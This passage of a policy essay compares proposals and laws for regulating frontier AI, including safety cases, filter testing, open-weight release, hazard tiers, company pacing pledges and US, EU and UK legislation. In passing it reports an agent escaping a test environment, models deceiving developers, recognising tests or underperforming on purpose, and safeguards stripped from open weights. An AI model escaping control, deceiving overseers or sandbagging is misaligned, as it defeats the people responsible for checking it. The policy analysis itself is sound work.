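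That limit protects only the computers it covers, but a company that sells access to a model may keep copies in several data centres, some owned by other companies. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed security requirements for services that host models and organisations that offer models to the public, as well as for developers and users.

A rule requiring filters needs a performance standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, each succeeds about 7% of the time, and an attacker with 50 attempts gets through about 97% of the time. Those results are a year old and newer safeguards may do better, but a company should also close the accounts of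 people who keep trying, because each extra attempt raises their chance of getting through.

A regulator that wanted a filter to miss fewer than 1% of attacks could require it to block all of 300 test attacks. A filter with a true miss rate of 1% would pass that test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This calculation holds only if the testers vary their attacks and are as skilled as real attackers. Three hundred rewordings of one request would reveal very little, so the developer shouldn't choose the attacks.

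### Staged release and open weights

Staged release is meant to catch harms that nobody thought to test for. The developer starts with a few users, watches what happens, and expands if nothing goes wrong. Suppose 1,000 vetted customers each have 20 conversations a day for 30 days, for a total of 600,000. A failure that happens once in a million conversations has about a 45% chance of appearing during the trial. At 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about 100 times a day.

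The vetted customers in a staged release probably won't include the people the regulator is worried about, so a first month without incidents is weak evidence about misuse. The stronger argument for staging is that it gives defenders time, since security firms can use a new model to find and repair flaws in common software before criminals have it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that nobody can recall published weights and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards with further training. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that removing the safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered.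 It clearly no longer refused such requests, though its answer doesn't prove that the instructions would have worked. A useful test of an open model therefore has to use a version without safeguards.

*Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness that depend on a rigorous risk assessment. Evidence can lift the restrictions on release, so the proposal amounts to a safety case, but a mistaken release is permanent. A fixed backstop would forbid anyone to publish weights above a set level of capability, whatever the assessment concluded. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists irreversible release as a separate gap in the UK's framework, which seems right because a regulator can correct most other mistakes later.

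### Rules inside the company

Release rules don't cover a model that only the developer's staff use. The committee also found too few controls on training, internal use and containment, and no power to restrict or halt deployment.

An automatic stop, such as OpenAI's pause for training runs with unanswered alerts, applies before release. Its value depends on how sensitive the alarm is. Suppose a monitor examines a million actions a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000. If every alarm stopped the run, false alarms would interrupt it ten times a day, and staff would soon ask for a less sensitive alarm. At one false alarm in 100 million actions, they would interrupt it about once every 100 days, but the monitor might then miss real misbehaviour. A law that requires an automatic stop without addressing this trade-off lets the developer decide how sensitive the alarm should be. An inspector could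 check the setting by secretly feeding the monitor known examples of misbehaviour.

A cap on the pace of capability growth goes further, because it restricts what a company may build. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. The SAFE AI Act, a draft US bill, would let the government impose such limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks it among the strongest so far. Any such cap needs a measure of capability, and compute is becoming a worse measure.

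### Hazard levels

Few models need all of these restrictions. In a tiered design, the regulator sorts models into hazard levels, each with its own fixed safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal from November 2026, would have federal agencies set the levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would include the standards institute NIST, Department of Energy laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies. They would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

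The proposal borrows from two older systems. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities by whether an accident could cause serious harm beyond the site, across it, or only close to the source. For the two lower categories, the sorting begins with a threshold quantity for each radioactive material. A facility that holds several materials reaches a category when

amount₁/threshold₁ + amount₂/threshold₂ + … ≥ 1.

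A building with 60% of the threshold for one material and 50% of the threshold for another therefore falls into the category, even though it is below both thresholds.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels for laboratories. At level 2, for moderate hazards, scientists restrict access to the laboratory and use safety cabinets for work that could release infectious droplets. At level 4, for agents such as Ebola, they wear air-supplied suits or handle the agents inside sealed cabinets. The laboratory's own institution usually assesses which level an experiment needs.

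An inspector can weigh plutonium, and a laboratory generally knows which virus it is handling, but a frontier model has nothing comparable to measure or identify. Its hazard level would have to come from tests of dangerous capabilities, which have the same weaknesses here as in a safety case. Although no evidence could lift the safeguards required at a given level, a model could still get too few safeguards if whoever assigns its level relies on flawed test results.

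Suppose a model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks may be released only to vetted firms, while a model that solves fewer may be released to the public. A model with a true success rate of 52% has about a 31% chance of scoring below half on a test of 100 tasks. If the developer can run the test three times and report the lowest score, the chance rises to about 67%, so the developer has an incentive to retest. A European bank has a similar incentive to lower its estimate when it puts an unrated company's probability of default just above 0.5%.

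The American proposal would put federal examiners inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, to check that safeguards match each model's risk. It doesn't specify who would place a new model on the risk scale. If the developer chose the placement and the examiners reviewed it, they would be in much the same position as the German supervisors who approved banks' risk models. If the examiners chose it, the developer would have less influence, but the government would need enough people who can find the limits of a new model's capabilities within a few weeks.

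The agencies that write the scale may also have mixed motives. According to the proposal, the Pentagon spent nearly $200 million in 2025 on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work. Defence officials would therefore help set hazard levels for products they want to buy.

Vague definitions make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as the potential to amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the potential to introduce unprecedented ones. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model that finds software flaws a hundred times faster than before is High or Critical.

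A regulator can limit the harm from assigning a model to the wrong level by keeping every new frontier model at the highest level until outside testers place it lower. It can also require weight security and a basic filter at all levels, so that a misclassified model still has some protection.

### Anthropic's delay and waiting period

Two companies announced or proposed limits of their own on 30 November 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on risk could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation and described Anthropic's first voluntary steps towards it. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had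 also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its weights, and that it moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. Faisal (2026) added in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The six weeks are therefore a fixed minimum, after which Anthropic uses its own judgement to decide whether to proceed.

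In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, but the estimate leaves out what the company does with the time. A hundred people working on safety for six weeks would do about 11 years of one person's work, which might matter more than the two or three days.

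Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent a loop in which each model quickly builds a better one. He proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and compared it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

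The wording lets Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier and when training has finished. Staff might learn a lot from a nearly finished version before the 14 days begin. An outside evaluator with access to the logs could check how staff used the model, but research on making models follow instructions can also make them more capable, so the evaluator would need a definition of capabilities research that the company couldn't reinterpret in its favor.

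In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much the waiting period would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

| Wait after each new frontier model | Estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new model, but not by much, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

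Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at how little Anthropic had offered. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to only 84 days, even if all research stopped during the waits.

Both estimates depend on guesses about a process that nobody has observed, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. Still, they suggest that a 14-day wait is unlikely to slow progress much. The wait would be more useful for testing than for slowing progress. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the model's most concerning behaviour, and two weeks would give testers a much better chance of finding such behaviour before a model helps to design its successor.

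### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

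OpenAI wants to measure progress with *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it a probability of one in five has a perplexity of 5, so a lower score means a better model. Under a limit of this kind, nobody could go below a given perplexity without demonstrating adequate safeguards.

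A regulator with access to a model could calculate its perplexity on secret text without the experts that a hacking test needs to draw out dangerous abilities. But perplexity doesn't reflect much of what happens after pretraining. Reinforcement learning, better tools and longer reasoning can make a model far better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. Further training can also make a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the rule would have to specify which version to test.

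Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They do not say where it should be set, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. They argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and say that OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, had "a real competitive cost".

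*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) called the post's proposal a fancy way of proposing no limits. That is about right if each company judges its own safeguards. If a regulator judged them, the proposal would resemble a series of compulsory safety cases, each required at a threshold agreed beforehand. It would still lack a fixed backstop, because good enough evidence would lift any limit.

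### Objections to required safeguards

Critics object that a required safeguard will soon be out of date. Legislators can partly avoid this by requiring a result, such as a maximum miss rate against skilled testers, rather than a particular technique. In its October proposals, OpenAI recommends establishing consensus safeguards now and strengthening them as capabilities grow.

Letting a regulator update a standard is risky because a regulator that can tighten it can usually loosen it too, which European banks hope theirs will do. A law could let officials tighten a standard on their own but require a vote of the legislature to weaken it. Some useless rules would then last longer than they should.

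Safeguards also hinder useful work. Suppose one in 100,000 biology questions is dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of the dangerous questions and 1% of the harmless ones. It will block about 1,050 harmless questions for every dangerous one it blocks. That may be acceptable for stopping a pandemic if the questions come mostly from students, but it is a heavy burden for a vaccine laboratory. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, an older report by a US government agency, warned that restricting open weights could slow research, including safety research, and push talent and investment abroad. Cyber restrictions can also harm defenders, who need strong models to find flaws before attackers do.

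Vetted access answers much of this objection, since a known vaccine laboratory or security firm can have a less restrictive version. It works less well for independent researchers and small companies, who have fewer credentials and less time for paperwork. Waiting periods have a smaller downside, because if a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by only 37 days, it postpones the benefits by about the same amount.

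The hardest objection to answer is that the rules restrain only those who comply. The *International AI Safety Report* found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and many of the best open models come from China. If an American model refuses a criminal's request, the criminal may therefore get help from an open model a few months later.

Within one country, a binding rule makes it easier for a company to be cautious, because its competitors must follow the rule too. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Even a few months before an open model catches up can be valuable if defenders use the time to repair software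 or prepare for an outbreak.

How far domestic rules can go beyond that depends on how much time safety work needs. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours slower development at home and cooperation with China on safety, while keeping export controls. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate an international agreement, and resume only if China refused.

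## What laws and bills now require

The European Union and three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. None requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, though some bills in the US Congress would. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills as of early December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October.

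The table compares these with British offshore oil, where an operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case.

| Regime | Who writes the evidence | Who checks it | Who has to prove what | What no evidence can lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore oil | Operator | HSE | Operator must satisfy HSE before it starts work | Fixed rules, such as shutdown valves on pipelines |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developer, often with outside testers | European Commission | Commission must justify restricting a model | Duties to assess and reduce risk, secure the model and report incidents |
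| California, New York and Illinois | Developer | State officials, plus outside auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Developer needs no approval | Duties to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | New federal regulator | Developer must win approval before release | The need for approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Developer, and government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Department | Developer must meet federal standards, and the government can also block a model it finds too dangerous | Whatever fixed standards or growth limits the government sets |
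| Revised FRONTIER Act | Developer and independent verification organisations | New federal regulator | Government must find a model dangerous enough to block | Procedural duties only |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | Commerce Department, then a federal court | Government must prove an imminent catastrophic risk | Mainly duties to undergo evaluation and report |

Most entries in the last column are duties to write, publish or report something. Good test results don't excuse a developer from these duties, but a developer can fulfil nearly all of them and still release a dangerous model.

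### The European Union

The AI Act comes closer to requiring a safety case than any other law in force. The developer of a model that poses systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

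Under the code, a developer writes a framework that defines how much risk it will accept. For each new model, it then sends the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable, how much margin for error is left, and what could invalidate the explanation (its "defeaters"). The report covers most of what Buhl and colleagues ask for in a safety case, including defeaters. The developer must also bring in independent testers, unless the model is comparable to one already known to be safe or no qualified testers are available.

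The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A developer can't leave one out even if it considers the risk unlikely, just as an offshore operator can't leave out explosions. But the developer still chooses how much of each risk to accept, a choice that regulators normally make in other industries.

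The developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to accept the report. If the Commission is dissatisfied, it can demand more information, test the model itself, and then require safeguards or restrict the model's sale. It has had these powers since August 2026, along with the power to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But people will usually have been using the model for a while by the time the Commission has assembled its case.

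The same Act bans some uses of AI outright, including certain kinds of social scoring. A company can't get around that ban by showing that its scoring system is accurate. European legislators wrote such fixed rules for particular uses of AI, but left the assessment of catastrophic risks from frontier models to developers.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and decides whether to release a model. With each release, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

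A developer breaks SB 53 if it ignores its own framework, but not if it writes a weak one. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, while a competitor sets its limit at 90%. If both release models that solve 60%, only the more cautious company has broken the law. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, because outsiders can compare them and complain about weak ones. A company can change its framework, as OpenAI did in 2025, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

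Singer and colleagues see the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policies, and say it should not be the final policy. By that standard, it is a sensible first step. They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the state hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the act close to SB 53. The prohibition would have held developers to a standard they had not written themselves, though it would not have been a fixed backstop, because whether a risk is unreasonable depends on the evidence. The amended act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to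 report an incident.

Illinois's SB 315 follows the same pattern. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires outside audits, but only from 2028, and frontier developers replace their models within months. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but unless the auditor can also judge whether those were the right tests, the company is still judged against its own framework.

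Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a federal draft from June 2026. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk requires the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a single incident, while the federal draft had no such condition. If criminals used a model in 20 separate attacks that killed three people each, the total of 60 deaths would exceed California's threshold of 50, but no single attack would come near it.

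The state laws also generally count an event as a safety incident only if it causes actual harm, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. A model that broke out of a test and entered another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore go unreported. This is a serious omission, because near misses are some of the best evidence a regulator can get about disasters that haven't happened yet. The June draft dropped the harm requirement but left out deception.

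Agreeing on a better definition can take years. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had not settled which incidents companies must report (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026).

### The federal bills

The White House has moved faster than the states on audits. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, at least a year ahead of Illinois. How much the audits achieve will depend on what the auditors can see and what happens if they object to a release.

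All three bills in Congress would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The bills differ most in what a developer would have to do when nobody has shown that its model is dangerous.

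The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Independent verification organisations would supply the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a licensing regime that would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Of the bills, it is the most like a safety case regime, because a developer with weak evidence could not release its model.

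Approval still depends on the quality of the evidence behind it. If a verification organisation missed a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, the regulator could approve the model for general release in good faith. German bank supervisors had to approve each internal risk model, and the approved models still underestimated defaults. A licensing law would have a fixed backstop only if it also required certain safeguards of every licensed model, such as secure weights and a working pathogen filter.

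The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards fixed backstops. Its sponsors released an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Models would have to meet government safety standards, which could include requirements that apply whatever a developer's risk assessment concludes. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. This would be a large change from the state laws, which deal with internal use mainly through the developer's own assessments.

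The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the inputs they use to build them. If those inputs included compute, a limit on them could work as a ceiling. The wording suggests that companies might propose the limits themselves, in which case CAISI would need the power to reject limits that are too loose. Otherwise, a company that expected its models to improve by 40% in a year could set its limit at 50%.

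CAISI could also require companies to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Such a ban would be a fixed backstop if CAISI applied it to every company regardless of how well its models behaved in tests. Inspectors would still have to distinguish real oversight from cases where an employee approves hundreds of experiments a day without reading them.

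The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company would pay for some of the harm that currently falls on other people, and so have a financial reason to look for dangers its safety case had missed. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

The draft's biggest weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, developers would not have to meet most of its requirements until the second half of 2028. Until then, the government would have to identify dangerous models and act on them with few of the evaluators and standards the bill is meant to provide.

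The sponsors of the Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer outline seem to want both fixed backstops and developer-built safety cases. In Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy, the only Republican of the three, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, which puts the burden on the developer. Jacobs wants a law under which safety "never depends on a company's promise", which requires more than evidence from the developer.

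### FRONTIER and the weaker proposals

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version, introduced by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, already relied heavily on outside verification. It would have required companies to register, publish a framework and undergo annual audits, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The government would have licensed the auditors and applied conflict-of-interest rules to them. Anyone who violated an emergency order to suspend a model could have faced a civil penalty of up to $10 million or up to ten years in prison.

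Licensing makes it harder for auditors to win business by being lenient, because the regulator can revoke a bad auditor's licence. But if there is no federal standard for a safe model, an auditor will mostly check the company against the company's own framework. In the hacking example, the developer that set its limit at 90% would pass. The government could still block the model, but only if it decided the model was dangerous.

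Congress has considered other designs in 2026. A bill led by Representative Ted Lieu would require AI companies to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The switch is clearly a fixed requirement, because developers would have to build it however safe their models looked. Officials would need evidence of an emergency to use it, and it would not stop copies of a model whose weights were already public.

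In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions. Because it is a principle rather than a rule, a developer could use its safety case to defend itself. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

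OpenAI's federal blueprint would require every frontier model to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI had one team that needed six weeks for each model, it could finish eight or nine evaluations a year. If developers released 15 models in that year, at least six would reach the public without a complete evaluation, even though the developers had followed the rules.

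A missed deadline has the opposite effect under a safety case regime. If HSE hasn't accepted an offshore operator's safety case, the operator can't start work. That protects the public when the regulator is understaffed, but it also means the regulator's delays hold up the operator. A government that chose this default for AI would need to hire enough evaluators to avoid delaying safe models for months.

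### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), a model could be blocked under the draft only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

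Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each company and its models. The company could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. If they found an imminent risk, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Commerce could not then block the model on its own. It would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). It would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't direct the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

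Critics also disliked the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports, which shows how lax such reviews can be. A ban on payment for favourable results doesn't remove the problem, because an evaluator known to be strict may not get the next contract.

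The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Commerce could not set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Hashim finds this indefensible for a company that expects AI to advance so quickly, and he argues that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law.

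He does credit the draft with good security provisions and with covering containment failures and the risks of automated AI research, where he thinks it improves on the July version of FRONTIER. An Anthropic spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints.

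Critics sometimes underrate the case for involving a court. Officials with an unrestricted power to block models could use it to punish a company they disliked, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch. But a law can guard against this without making the government prove danger first. It could require the regulator to publish its reasons and decide by a deadline, and let the developer appeal to a court while the model stays unreleased.

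### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, as it usually is with frontier AI. For example, the laboratory trial of novices by Hong and colleagues left open whether AI helped or hindered them. A developer could not use that trial to prove that its model was harmless, and the Commerce Department could not use it to prove that the model created an imminent risk. A safety case regime would therefore block the model's release, while Anthropic's draft would allow it.

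Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good. If the benefit of releasing a safe model counts as 1, releasing this model has an expected harm of 0.3 × 10, or 3, and an expected benefit of 0.7. A court that blocks a model only when danger is more likely than not, the usual standard in American civil cases, would rule against the government and allow the release, even though the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. The same would happen at any probability between about 9% and 50%.

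A safety case regime can also be too strict. If the chance of danger is only 5%, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.5, while holding it back has an expected loss of 0.95. A regulator that demands near certainty will still refuse, and society will lose a model that was probably worth releasing. The right standard depends on how bad the worst outcome would be, and even a 5% chance of danger could be too high for a model that might help cause a pandemic.

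The word "imminent" in the draft makes the government's task harder still. A model that explains how to make a pathogen may be dangerous from the day of its release, but the attack could come a year later, from someone nobody has identified. The developer's lawyers could reasonably argue that no particular attack was imminent. The word applies much more clearly to a model that is already breaking into hospital computer systems.

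Developers hold most of the evidence about their models' safety. If the government has to prove that a model is unsafe, developers benefit from every test they didn't run. Under a safety case regime, the developer has to show that the model is safe, so missing tests count against it. Embedded evaluators would narrow the information gap between developers and the government, but they would not settle which side prevails when tests are inconclusive.

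### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive set out a broader plan. Amodei wants legislation to rest on five principles:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators must work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself with little or no human involvement.
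5. Governments and industry must pace the frontier as a whole.

The first two largely extend what SB 53 and SB 315 already require. Embedded evaluators would help with one of the main weaknesses of a written safety case, since someone with an employee's access can notice a missing test. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

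The fourth and fifth principles could produce fixed backstops. Amodei also proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for capabilities research, which would apply even if the company had an excellent safety case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Whether that claim is true affects how strict the limits should be. If careful work is enough to make AI safe, a short wait to do that work may suffice, but if nobody knows how to make a much more capable model safe, the same wait will only postpone the problem.

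The principles are an outline and don't settle what should happen if an embedded evaluator finds a serious danger two days before a release, the question that caused the most trouble in October. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, the regulator could withhold approval, while under the leaked draft the evaluator's report would only start the process of persuading a court. Anyone turning the principles into a bill would have to choose between these approaches, and the choice would affect companies at least as much as the evaluators' access would.

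### The House of Commons committee

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI, although it has used safety cases in other industries for decades. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in its November 2026 report that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

The committee lists the absence of safety evidence before release among its ten gaps and recommends that the government close all of them. Such evidence would do little good unless several of the other gaps closed at the same time. If the government demanded evidence without defining acceptable harm, developers would choose their own standard, as they do under the EU's code. The government would also need independent people to verify developers' claims and a legal power to restrict or halt a model that failed.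 With all four measures in place, Britain would have something close to the offshore regime, in which the developer makes the safety case and a public body decides whether to accept it.

The committee doesn't think that would be enough by itself. It recommends combining specific rules for known risks with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for people affected by AI, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The specific rules could serve as fixed backstops, while the general duty would cover dangers the rules don't yet address. A safety case would help show whether a developer had met the general duty, but need not excuse the developer from the specific rules.

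Britain would also have trouble applying any of this to most of the leading models because, as the committee acknowledges, firms in the United States and China develop them outside British jurisdiction. Britain could require evidence before a company sold its model to British customers, but it could not inspect a training run in California or stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights. The committee is therefore collecting evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety and security.

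## The arguments for and against a fixed backstop

The argument for putting a fixed backstop under developers' safety cases has four premises:

1. Developers have reason to understate risk.
2. Reviewers cannot reliably detect understated risk.
3. A wrongly approved model may do irreversible harm.
4. A fixed rule can catch enough of the errors at an acceptable cost.

Someone could accept that safety cases will sometimes be wrong and still reject the backstop, arguing that it would catch too few of the mistakes or restrict too many harmless models.

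### Objections to each premise

Developers also have reasons to be honest. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine whether the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) process for approving medicines would suit frontier AI. They point out that a drug company with new products on the way has a strong incentive to behave well with the regulator, because its profits depend on future approvals. AI developers release new models even more often, so losing a regulator's trust would soon hurt them.

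But banks also dealt with the same supervisors year after year, and the German banks' risk estimates were still too low where those estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. Concern for its reputation restrains a company only if it expects someone to notice that its estimates are too low. The evidence against AI developers is weaker than the evidence against banks, but the argument can hold even if developers don't deliberately understate risk, because short testing periods and models that recognise tests also produce estimates that are too low.

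Reviewers could get better at finding these errors. Schuett and colleagues think it is much easier to judge whether a company's safety practices are adequate than to specify them in advance, and regulators can ask outside experts for help. HSE's assessors found hundreds of serious issues in offshore safety cases this way.

More reviewers won't necessarily find a danger that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI may also become harder to review. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) warn that risk models may become less useful if AI models routinely underperform on purpose or outgrow the available tests. They think this will probably happen at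 about the level of capability where hard limits become necessary.

The premise about irreversible harm is too broad. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers and correct most bad releases. Holding back a useful model can also do permanent harm, for example if patients die before a delayed medicine reaches them. Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators against choosing the most restrictive response just because somebody can imagine a horrific outcome.

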